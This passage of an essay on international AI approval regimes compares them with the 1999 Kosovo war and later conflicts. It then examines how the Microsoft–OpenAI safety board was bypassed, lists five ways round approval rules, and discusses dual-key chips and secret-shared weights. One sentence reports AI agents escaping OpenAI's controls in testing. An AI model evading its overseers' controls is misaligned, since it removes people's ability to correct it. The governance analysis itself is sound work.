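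NATO had threatened air strikes the day after resolution 1199. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, then agreed with the American envoy Richard Holbrooke to withdraw his forces and admit the monitors. The Council endorsed this deal without mentioning the threat that helped produce it. An AI body could be in the same awkward position if one member threatened to sabotage a laboratory and the others then welcomed the laboratory's concessions.

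The deal soon broke down. The guerrillas took advantage of the withdrawal, and Yugoslav forces returned with tanks and heavy artillery. On 15 January 1999 they killed 45 people in the village of Račak, where the monitors found evidence of summary killings. At talks in Rambouillet, France, the Kosovo Albanians accepted a peace plan and Yugoslavia refused it. Yugoslavia's delegate later told the Council that his country had been offered a choice between giving up territory and losing it by force. The monitors left on 19 March, and the bombing started five days later.

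The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, blamed Russia for making the pressure on Milošević less credible at every critical moment, until NATO had to carry out its threat. If he was right, the expected veto made war more likely, though any party whose threats have failed could make the same complaint.

### The bombing and its cost

NATO needs every member's agreement for an operation like the Kosovo air campaign, so any of its 19 governments could have stopped the war. Greece took no part in the strikes, asked several times for a halt and openly considered using its veto, but never did.

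Several members expected the campaign to last a few days. After four weeks with little success, NATO extended its attacks to military and industrial sites in Serbia itself. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice. The court said it was "profoundly concerned", but it lacked jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the war was legal.

The American delegate told the Council that the fighting had displaced more than 250,000 people by 26 March, about one in ten of Kosovo's population. By a commonly cited estimate, about 2,000 people on all sides had died before the bombing began. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel of experts set up on Sweden's initiative, estimated that about 863,000 people fled or were driven out of the province during the bombing campaign and another 590,000 were displaced within it. About 10,000 people died during the campaign,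 most of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO's bombs.

Most of the killing and expulsion took place after NATO had begun a war to prevent it. Supporters of the war think Milošević would have done much of this anyway. Bosnia's ambassador told the Council that Belgrade's strategy was to let NATO bomb while its own forces hurried to finish the ethnic cleansing. According to Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, the commission found it unclear whether the bombing provoked the expulsions, but thought it created conditions that made them feasible. This uncertainty matters because the moral case for the war depends on how many people it saved.

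On 3 June Milošević accepted a peace plan drafted by the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia. A Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped negotiate the agreement. NATO ended its campaign on 10 June, and the Council adopted resolution 1244 the same day. The resolution put Kosovo under UN administration and authorised an international force, in which NATO had the largest part, to keep order. Both missions continue until the Council votes to end them, so Russia cannot close them by vetoing a renewal.

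### Why a failed condemnation gave no permission

Two days after the bombing began, the Council voted on a draft by Russia, Belarus and India that called NATO's action a "flagrant violation" of the Charter and demanded an immediate halt. China, Namibia and Russia voted in favour and the other 12 members voted against (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force*, 1999). *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (Miller, 1999) reported that the size of the defeat surprised many diplomats. Even without the five NATO members then on the Council, the draft would have lost by seven votes to three.

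India complained that three permanent members had cast vetoes. Canada replied that they had not, and France agreed. A permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, and this one received only three of the nine votes it needed.

The members' own explanations make it hard to believe some scholars' argument that the Council tacitly approved the war by refusing to condemn it. A government can reject a one-sided condemnation of a war without supporting the war. Malaysia said that the Council should sanction any use of force, but it objected that the draft ignored the Yugoslav offensive. Slovenia would have preferred the Council's authorisation. According to Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, Argentina and Gabon had opposed the attacks two days earlier, yet both voted against the draft.

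The voting rule is an even better reason not to treat a failed condemnation as permission. Britain, France and the United States were all taking part in the bombing, and any of them could have vetoed a condemnation that had enough votes. If that counted as permission, every permanent member could authorise its own wars by vetoing criticism of them, and Russia would have authorised its invasion of Ukraine this way in February 2022. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos call the Council's failure to condemn an act a "non-event", because the Council has decided nothing.

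Approval after the event would need a vote in favour. In 1992 the Council commended the West African states that had intervened in Liberia without its permission, and some lawyers count this as approval, though others dispute it. Some also read resolution 1244 as approval of the Kosovo war. Alain Pellet, a French international lawyer, argued that the Council had clearly endorsed the war's consequences and would not have endorsed the consequences of a crime. But the Council had to deal with the situation in Kosovo in June 1999, regardless of who had caused it. An AI approval body would face the same pressure if a developer published a model's weights without approval. It might have to issue safety advice for the model's users, and the developer should not be able to present that advice as consent.

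### The arguments about legality

NATO never gave a full legal argument of its own. In a report a year later, its secretary general listed considerations that its members had agreed were together a sufficient legal basis, including Yugoslavia's failure to obey the earlier resolutions, the risk of a humanitarian disaster and the small chance of getting another resolution. The member governments gave differing reasons, and Franchini and Tzanakopoulos suspect that many were deliberately vague.

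France argued that NATO's action drew its legitimacy from the Council's authority, because Yugoslavia had ignored the binding demands in the Council's earlier resolutions. Belgium took a similar position in court. This argument is weak, because Russia and China had let the resolutions pass while saying publicly that the resolutions did not permit force. Accepting it would also be dangerous, because an approver that expects others to treat a warning as permission will veto the warning too, and the body will then be unable to agree even on mild measures. An AI agreement should therefore require any permission to be explicit, so that an approver can safely allow a reprimand or an inspection.

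Britain argued that force is lawful without the Council's express authorisation when nothing else can avert an immediate and overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Belgium made this argument as well as the one about resolutions. For a right of humanitarian intervention to exist in customary law, states would have to act on it regularly and accept it as law, and there is little evidence that they do. Belgium cited earlier interventions such as India's in East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam's in Cambodia in 1978, but the intervening states had mostly claimed self-defence. Even among NATO's members, only Belgium and Britain clearly relied on a right of humanitarian intervention. Germany's foreign minister insisted that the decision "must not become a precedent".

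In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force*, the German lawyer Bruno Simma (1999) argued that NATO had broken the law, though narrowly. He thought "only a thin red line" separated its action from legality because it had stayed as close as it could to the Security Council's resolutions. He also considered the threat of air strikes in October 1998 a breach. He accepted that terrible dilemmas can leave a government no choice but to act outside the law, but he wanted such cases to remain isolated to limit the damage to the rules.

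Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge who had been the first president of the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, agreed that the bombing was illegal but thought it morally justified in *Ex iniuria ius oritur* ("law arises from a wrong") (Cassese, 1999). He suggested that the bombing might gradually lead to a new rule permitting force solely to end large-scale atrocities. A few months later, after seeing how other governments had reacted, he concluded that it was too early to say that such a rule had emerged.

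The independent commission called the war "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted, RFE/RL reported. But the commission said Kosovo taught "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" rather than opening an era of humanitarian intervention.

Russia, China and India rejected all these justifications. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, told the Council that NATO was replacing law with force and predicted that bombing would cause the humanitarian disaster it was supposed to prevent. India's delegate said that governments representing half of humanity had opposed the bombing, so NATO could hardly claim to act for the international community. The Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, issued a milder declaration. In the passage that Franchini and Tzanakopoulos quote, the movement asked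 for an end to all hostilities without naming NATO. In September 1999, however, ministers from the Group of 77, by then 132 developing countries, rejected the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention".

The critics have the stronger legal argument. The moral question is closer, and some of NATO's opponents said little about how they would have protected the Albanians. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, tried to be fair to both sides on the first day of bombing. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement* (1999), he regretted Belgrade's refusal to settle and said that the Council should be involved in any decision to use force, but he also accepted that force may sometimes be legitimate in the pursuit of peace.

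### What governments did with the precedent

Canada responded by setting up a commission to work out when outsiders may intervene. Its 2001 report introduced the responsibility to protect, the idea that other countries must act when a state can't or won't protect its people from serious harm. The report kept the decision with the Security Council, saying the task was to make the Council work better rather than find alternatives to it. It also warned that if the Council failed to act in a shocking case, governments might act without it.

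World leaders adopted a version of the idea at a UN summit in 2005, but they left out that warning. Under their text, any use of force to protect people from atrocities needs the Council's authorisation. Kosovo therefore led governments to agree more clearly on when they should help, but it didn't change the veto over force. The Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya in 2011, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO then helped Libyan rebels overthrow their government, and both countries complained that NATO had gone far beyond what the Council had authorised. Later that year, they vetoed a draft resolution on Syria for the first time. Exceeding a permission can make the next one harder to get, as can acting without one.

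A government can easily persuade itself that a veto doesn't count, as the argument about Iraq shows. Early in 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said he might go to war without a new resolution if a permanent member blocked it with an "unreasonable" veto. His attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March that the law contains no such exception. Three days later France's president said his country would vote against the draft resolution whatever the circumstances, and the British government blamed France for the deadlock.

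Yet Britain and the United States had also failed to secure nine votes for the draft, so it would probably have failed even without a veto. They withdrew it and invaded Iraq, arguing that earlier resolutions gave them authority. When the Council adopted the latest of these in November 2002, the American ambassador assured members that it contained no hidden trigger for war. The invaders never found the stocks of banned weapons they had cited as their main justification.

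Russia used Kosovo to defend its own actions in Georgia. It said it sent troops there in August 2008 partly to stop a genocide in South Ossetia, a breakaway region, where it claimed about 2,000 people had died. An inquiry commissioned by the European Union found no genocide, and the count of South Ossetian civilian deaths fell to 162. After sending in troops, Russia also recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent, and pointed out that Western governments had recognised Kosovo in February 2008.

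President Putin cited Kosovo again when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He relied mainly on Kosovo's declaration of independence rather than on NATO's war, but Franchini and Tzanakopoulos also find "distinct overtones of humanitarian intervention" in Russia's case. The comparison is poor because there had been no mass killing in Crimea, no Council demands and no year of negotiations, and NATO's members did not annex Kosovo. Still, Russia had a fair complaint about what followed the war. The Council had reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over Kosovo in resolution 1244, and the countries that brought the matter back to the Council in 1999 recognised Kosovo's independence in 2008 without the Council's agreement.

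The American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, also without the Council's authorisation. The United States claimed self-defence in a letter to the Council, and American officials cited the protection of their forces and of Israel. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, found that the letter did not identify a legal basis for the attack (*An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued in November that future risks alone don't justify self-defence (EconoTimes, *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes*, 2026). He also warned that governments endanger the world's legal order if they place power above law (Hindustan Times, *Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accuses US and Israel*, 2026).

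Araghchi represents the country under attack, but his point about future risks is serious and applies equally to AI. The war has killed thousands of people and caused an energy crisis, according to the International Bar Association's *President Trump’s war*. A UN fact-finding mission has concluded that the United States committed war crimes in it. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. The Council condemned Iran's retaliation in March but has never condemned the strikes, and an American veto would block any attempt to do so.

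### Five tests for an unauthorised act

Lawyers who would allow some humanitarian interventions have proposed many sets of conditions for them. Most say that the harm must be grave, other remedies must be exhausted, states should preferably act together, and the force used must be limited. What happened after the Kosovo intervention suggests adding that states should afterwards return to the body they bypassed.

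| Test | Kosovo, 1999 | Iraq, 2003 | Crimea, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm, with good evidence | Monitors had documented killings, and the Council had warned of a catastrophe | No stocks of banned weapons found | No mass killing |
| Alternatives exhausted | A year of demands and talks, but no request to the General Assembly | UN inspectors were still at work | No serious attempt |
| Collective action | 19 allies, each with a veto | A coalition, opposed by several close allies | Russia alone |
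| Limited means | Air strikes that grew from days to 78 days | Invasion and occupation | Annexation |
| Return to the body | Resolution 1244, on the day the bombing ended | The Council recognised the occupation two months later | Russia vetoed the draft on its referendum |

Kosovo does far better on the tests than the other cases, though it doesn't clearly pass any of them. NATO never took the matter to the General Assembly, where Russia and China had no veto. Its aircraft bombed from about 15,000 feet to protect their crews, and some lawyers think this alone disqualifies the campaign as humanitarian. In April 1999, the UN's human rights chief complained that NATO was the "sole judge" of what it could bomb.

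Her complaint applies to the tests as a whole. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos ask who would decide whether an intervention meets such conditions, and find no good answer. The rule restrains nobody if each government judges its own case, and an alliance that judges for itself is in much the same position. If the Council judges, a permanent member can veto the finding.

This is a serious objection to writing the tests into law as a licence to act, but a less serious one to having outsiders use them to judge an act afterwards. Few governments will be neutral, but the claims about Iraq's banned weapons and the death toll in South Ossetia could be checked, and both looked much weaker once they were.

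A government can also easily pass the test of returning to the body without meaning it. If it has already won, it gives up little by asking the Council to help run the territory. The return means more if it gives the objectors some control over what happens next and the government later keeps to the terms.

### Disabling a dangerous project after a veto

Suppose five states belong to an AI agreement that gives each of them a veto. Monitoring suggests that a laboratory in one of them is close to completing a model that nobody can control. Four members vote to halt the training run, the host state vetoes the decision, and the four shut down the laboratory's data centre with a cyberattack.

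Their case looks stronger than NATO's in one respect, because the model endangers their own populations as well as the host country's. But the evidence would probably be worse. Journalists can see refugees and mass graves, but the signs that a model is dangerous may exist only in a company's logs or a secret intelligence report. The harm also hasn't happened yet, so the case is closer to the claims about Iraq's weapons than to Kosovo.

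Agreement among four governments may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the probabilities are those in the earlier example of an emergency stop (0.8 for recognising a real emergency, 0.05 for a false alarm), and one review in every hundred involves a real emergency. If four governments investigate independently and all see an emergency, the odds are about 660 to 1 that it is real. If all four rely on one agency's report, the odds are about 6 to 1 that it is a false alarm. The host's veto is not evidence either way if the host would have protected its laboratory in any case. The coalition should therefore have to show that its members reached their conclusions separately, and the host could weaken the coalition's case by letting neutral inspectors in.

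How the four act matters as much as the evidence they have. They could stop supplying chips and cloud services, then cut the data centre's power, and bomb it only if everything else failed. Each step gives the host another chance to admit inspectors, but it also gives the laboratory time to copy the weights elsewhere. An attack may also hasten the harm, as the bombing of Yugoslavia may have done. A government that expects to lose its data centre has a reason to use the model while it still can.

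A much larger difference is the host's ability to retaliate. Yugoslavia could not seriously threaten the countries that bombed it, but the United States and China, the states most likely to build a dangerous model, have nuclear weapons. A coalition that attacked either one might start a war worse than the danger it wanted to remove, even if it was right about the model, so the case for force would have to be overwhelming. The case could be fairly strong against a small state that hosts a rogue project.

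The coalition would also have to admit what it had done. NATO announced its strikes, so Yugoslavia could take the matter to the Council and to court. Cyberattacks are easier to deny. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged responsibility. A coalition that hides its part in an attack cannot return to the body with evidence, and another state may retaliate against the wrong government.

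### Releasing a model because approval stalled

Suppose a developer has waited eight months for a decision, believes its model is safe and releases it without approval. The developer might say that the model would help doctors or protect computer networks. It might also say, quite possibly correctly, that an approver was stalling to help a rival company.

The developer's case depends partly on how the approvers voted. With the five approvers from the earlier example and even starting odds, four yes votes and one veto make the odds about 51 to 1 that the release is safe. Three yes votes and two vetoes make the odds of safety only 1.4 to 1, while two yes votes and three vetoes make the odds about 25 to 1 that it is unsafe. If the approvers never voted, their silence isn't evidence about safety, so the odds stay even.

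A developer therefore has a real grievance when a single approver vetoes a release after eight months. But odds of 51 to 1 that the release is safe still leave a 2% chance that it is unsafe, and that figure holds only if the approvers judged independently. A developer might reasonably accept that risk for hosted access to a modest model, but not for publishing the weights of a very dangerous one.

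The comparison with Kosovo fails most badly when a developer publishes its model's weights. NATO could stop bombing on any day, and it did stop when Milošević gave way. A developer can't recall published weights, so going back to the approval body afterwards would change nothing. A developer that only hosts its model can still shut off access, so it could still go back to the body and act on its decision.

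The developer also earns money from the release, while the public bears most of the risk. NATO's governments had interests too, including their alliance's credibility, but they were not selling anything. One way to test a developer's sincerity would be to hold all revenue from an unapproved release in a separate account until the approvers rule on it. A company that acted only to help hospitals or defenders should be able to accept this, at least for a few months.

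A developer acting alone fails the test of collective action too, and it usually has less drastic options. It can publish its safety evidence, sue, or ask the approvers to allow a smaller release. Going ahead would be easiest to defend in an emergency. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, the model can repair it, and the approvers have not answered. The developer could give access to a few hospital security teams, record every use and report it the same day. That would still break the rules, but most people would forgive it much more readily than a general release.

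### Forgiving a breach without permitting it

An agreement could list the tests as an exception, so that any act meeting them would be lawful. Governments would then know in advance what they might be able to defend, and would have a reason to gather evidence and limit the means they use. Britain still holds that humanitarian intervention is lawful when it meets such tests. But every government that wants to act will claim the exception, as Russia did in effect over Georgia.

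The American lawyer Thomas Franck preferred an approach from criminal law. A court may convict someone who broke the law for a very good reason but impose only a token penalty. Similarly, an unauthorised war would remain illegal, but other states could reduce the consequences if the circumstances were exceptional. Simma's position is similar. Under this approach, states would act at their own risk, which should discourage governments with weak evidence. However, a powerful state may face no real penalty in the first place.

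For AI the second approach seems better, because the agreement could define penalties in advance, such as a large fine or loss of access to shared chips. A member that acted without approval would have to admit it within a day, hand over its evidence and obey any order to stop. A panel of states, excluding that member, its target and their close allies, would then decide by majority whether to reduce the penalty. If the panel could not reach a majority, the full penalty would apply, so a deadlock would not amount to permission.

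## How approval rules are bypassed and what makes them hold

A penalty deters a breach only if somebody notices the breach and recognises it as one. NATO announced its bombing of Yugoslavia, but a company that gets round an approval rule is more likely to do it quietly, and its staff may believe the rule never applied to them. The closest real case involves two AI companies and a rule they wrote themselves.

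### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. Microsoft supplies computing power and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. In an October 2023 paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. A model that reaches an agreed capability threshold needs a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The companies' teams document the risks they have found and how they have reduced them. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately. It said that several frontier models had been through the joint review, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It did not explain how the board votes or what happens if the two companies disagree.

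In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India on Bing users who did not know they were talking to an unreleased model. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the safety board had not cleared the test. They also reported that OpenAI had advised against it and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". The New Yorker investigation was mainly about whether people close to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, trusted him, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). It drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

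Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. One of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which he had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says he did not tell them. It adds that in the same winter he told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

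It is still unclear who knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time, which might explain Altman's silence. But if OpenAI advised against the test, someone there must have known about it beforehand.

Microsoft changed its account of the Indian tests. A user in India complained about the chatbot on 23 November 2022, according to Fortune (2023). In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had. The evidence for the missing clearance and OpenAI's advice comes from the journalists' reporting, though according to Windows Central, the Wall Street Journal also found that the safety board had not approved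 the test. Microsoft's statement to the British government could still be accurate, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the public launch. However, the statement's passage on the board gave no indication that some of the public had already used the model.

A later dispute is about whether a model needed review at all. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had passed a similar allegation to the directors in 2023, but he later testified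 that he had heard it second-hand and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late (interview with OpenAI's lawyers, The American Lawyer, 2026), so the verdict does not settle what happened at the safety board. Musk also runs a competing AI company.

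One of Musk's expert witnesses, the law professor David Schizer, was asked to assume that the charge about GPT-4 Turbo was true. He said that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but he has a point, because everyone involved in a harmless unapproved release learns that the rule is optional.

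Microsoft could run the Indian test because it already had the model, the servers and the users, while the safety board had only a procedure. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for a law requiring government testing before the most advanced models are released. Such a law would make it harder for a company to decide for itself that a review doesn't apply, although requiring testing is weaker than requiring consent.

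### Five ways round the rule

Whether the Indian test broke the safety board's rule depends partly on what counts as a release. Putting a model in front of a search engine's customers looks like one, but a product team could call it an experiment. OpenAI likewise launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness.)

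The US government handled a preview more strictly in June 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reported that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" while OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. Under that arrangement, a preview can't grow into a general release unless someone decides it should.

A developer can also get much of a model's value without releasing it, by having it write code or do research inside the company. A rule that takes effect only at release doesn't cover such internal use, even though the agents that escaped OpenAI's controls in 2026 were still in testing or training. That September, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during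 tests.

Another way to bypass an approval rule is to move the work to a company or country it doesn't bind. The safety board binds only two companies, so a third company with a copy of the model wouldn't need its approval. Similarly, a treaty doesn't bind countries outside it. Forethought would exclude those countries from AI trade, but a country with its own chips and a large home market might accept that.

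A developer that can't avoid seeking approval may be able to replace the approvers. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, but most of the staff then threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days, and McCauley and Toner left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

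This example is imperfect because nobody removed the directors to release a particular model. Many employees sincerely thought the directors were wrecking the company. Even Murati, who had complained about Altman, wanted him to stay and saw a "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Still, approvers who can lose their seats within a week of using their strongest power will hesitate to use it.

Finally, a party can escape an approval rule by leaving the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only the one remaining day had to pass. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agreement should require a party that suspends its notice to go through the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

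| Form of bypass | Warning sign | A clause that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a release a test | The test has real customers but no end date or limit on numbers | Approval before anyone outside the developer uses the model |
| Using a model internally | Staff rely on it for ordinary work before anyone has applied for approval | Internal use counts as deployment above a set capability |
| Moving to an uncovered company or country | Staff, chips or copies of the weights go to a new subsidiary or partner | Duties follow the model to whoever holds it |
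| Replacing the approvers | Approvers lose their posts soon after a refusal, or the developer picks their successors | Fixed terms, with outsiders making the appointments |
| Withdrawing | A member stockpiles chips or starts to restrict inspectors | Long notice, and rules for existing models that outlast membership |

Each sign can have an innocent cause. Companies often open subsidiaries, and directors sometimes deserve to be removed. The approvers should treat a sign as a reason to ask questions, and they need a right to the answers. McCauley said she had thought of OpenAI's structure as built to resist investor pressure, but it depended on the leadership keeping the directors informed.

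### Bargaining with a party that can act alone

OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could have carried on without them at Microsoft. The staff had an outside option, meaning something worthwhile that a party can do without approval under the scheme. In 2001 the political scientist Erik Voeten built a model of Security Council bargaining around outside options. After the Cold War the United States could often act without the Council, alone or with allies, as it did over Kosovo. In his model, members with vetoes compare an American proposal with what the United States would do if they refused, rather than with the status quo. They may accept a compromise they dislike because it leaves them more influence than being ignored would.

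Suppose an AI agreement forbids large training runs unless two states both consent. The state leading in AI wants 100 runs a year, the other wants 20, and each prefers numbers closer to its own. If neither can act outside the agreement, they might settle on any number from 20 to 40, since both want at least 20 and the second state would rather have no runs than more than 40.

Now suppose the leader can carry out 80 runs a year on its own. Doing so would bring sanctions and lose it suppliers, which it considers as bad as losing 30 runs. Acting alone is therefore worth 50 runs to it, so it will refuse any offer below 50. The second state expects the leader to carry out 80 runs if the talks fail, so it will accept anything up to 80. The range of possible deals has moved from 20–40 runs to 50–80, although both states want what they wanted before and both still have a veto.

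| What the leader could do alone | Cost to the leader of doing so | Possible deals (runs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20 to 40 |
| 80 runs | 30 | 50 to 80 |
| 80 runs | 60 | 20 to 80 |
| 40 runs | 30 | 20 to 40 |

The last two rows matter most to a designer. Doubling the penalty for leaving lowers the minimum the leader will accept, which helps the second state if it makes the offers. But a leader that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer still gets close to 80, because even leaving with the doubled penalty is better for it than no runs. Halving what the leader could do alone removes its whole advantage, whoever makes the offer.

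The example also assumes that both states know all the numbers. If the second state thinks the leader would lose 60 by leaving, when it would really lose 30, it may offer only 20 runs. The leader then leaves, and both end up worse off than they would have been with a deal at 60. Leaders have good reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave, so the other side has some reason to doubt them even when they are telling the truth. A state may also prefer being ignored to giving its approval. Russia and China could perhaps have bargained for some say over the Kosovo war by offering to authorise a limited version of it, but they would have had to endorse that version publicly.

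If a company with a long lead can credibly tell the other AI labs that it will train its next model with or without a pact, they may accept a weak limit as better than none.

Smaller states can have outside options too. Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to start a rival AGI project, and that they should form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. It admits that such threats are far from likely today, but argues that they might not need to be very credible, since the plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions and so requires fairly little of it. In the example, withholding chips would reduce the 80 runs, not just raise their price.

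### Two keys for one missile

Approvers are much harder to ignore if the action needs something that only they can supply. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Neither government had to trust the other's promise to consult, because each held one of the two keys.

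Physical arrangements can be weaker than they look, however. Members of the US Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found allied fighter aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, and the only American control over them was a sentry with a rifle. The discovery helped bring in permissive action links, coded locks that delay attackers much longer than the minute or two they would need to overpower the sentry.

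Aarne and Petrie describe something close to a dual key for AI chips. Two blocs that distrust each other could each design and make a security processor, and every controlled chip would carry both. The chip would lock whenever their outputs differed, so a secret back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the chips, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Duplicating the processor might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of a chip's cost, which seems cheap for the added protection. The blocs would still need a casing that both trusted, perhaps made by placing one bloc's casing inside the other's.

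Placing data centres in different countries is a cruder form of control. Forethought's project would keep half of its computing power in the United States. If the American government seized that half, a training run that needed all the data centres for three months would take it roughly six. That would be a real obstacle to building the next model, but running the current one would take far fewer chips, so Forethought would also divide control of the weights.

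### Dividing a secret among nine founders

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, turns a k-of-n rule into arithmetic. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Choose a line that has the value 7 where *x* is zero, such as

7 + 3*x*

and give each person one point on it. At *x* = 1 the line has the value 10, at *x* = 2 it has 13, and at *x* = 3 it has 16. These are the three shares. The people with 10 and 13 can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so they go back one step from 10 and get 7. Those with 13 and 16 find the same slope and go back two steps from 13. Those with 10 and 16 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which again gives 3 a step and a secret of 7.

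One person can't recover the secret alone, because a line through a single point can have any slope and so can start from any number. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret.

Two points determine a line, so a line requires two shares. A curve with an *x*² term requires three, and a curve whose highest power is *k* − 1 requires *k*. Two thirds of Forethought's nine founders is six, so the curve would go up to *x*⁵, and each founder would hold one of nine points on it. It would make most sense for the secret to be the key that decrypts the weights, since a key is short and a frontier model's weights fill a very large file.

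Any six founders could then decrypt the model, and any four could prevent it by withholding their shares. The United States has one share, like every other founder, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave it out. Its allies could therefore decrypt a model over its objection, although they can't win a major decision without it under the project's voting rules.

One way to bring the two rules into line is to split the key into two numbers that add up to it. The United States would hold one number, and the other eight founders would share the second so that any five of them could recover it. Decryption would still take six founders, but the United States would have to be one of them. Any four of the others could still block it.

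### Copies, lost shares and other chips

Secret sharing controls who can decrypt the weights, and while they stay encrypted it is about as reliable as an approval rule can be. But chips need decrypted weights to run a model. Once six founders have agreed to decrypt the weights for one purpose, whoever controls the machines may be able to keep a copy or use them for something else without any further shares. To prevent this, the project would have to keep the decrypted weights inside secure hardware and erase them when the approved job ends.

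An even earlier problem is that the company training the model has the complete weights before there is anything to divide. The founders would therefore have to control the machines from the start of the training run. They should also generate the key jointly, because an official who created it alone and handed out the shares could keep the whole key.

A government may also lose a share in a fire or withhold it to get something unrelated, and spies may steal others. In the table's hypothetical case, each founder's share has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the project needs it and a separate 10% chance of being stolen, with all these events independent.

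| Shares needed out of nine | Chance that nobody can open the model | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | 61% | under 0.0001% |

Six looks like a good choice here. Requiring all nine would leave the model locked more often than not. But governments that withhold their shares will probably do so together. If the four chip-making founders quarrelled with the other five, the 0.8% figure would no longer apply, and the model would stay locked until they settled. That may be acceptable for a model that is not yet in use. If hospitals depend on it, the founders should agree beforehand that copies already running may continue during a dispute.

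Dividing one model's weights doesn't stop a member from training another model on other chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies look for anything missing from it. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to escape detection, but don't think this would stop the system from governing the most powerful models. That is plausible at any given moment, but it becomes a less safe assumption as training methods improve.

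They also suggest taking a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand, and examining them closely for tampering. If *n* chips have been tampered with, and the examination never misses one, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

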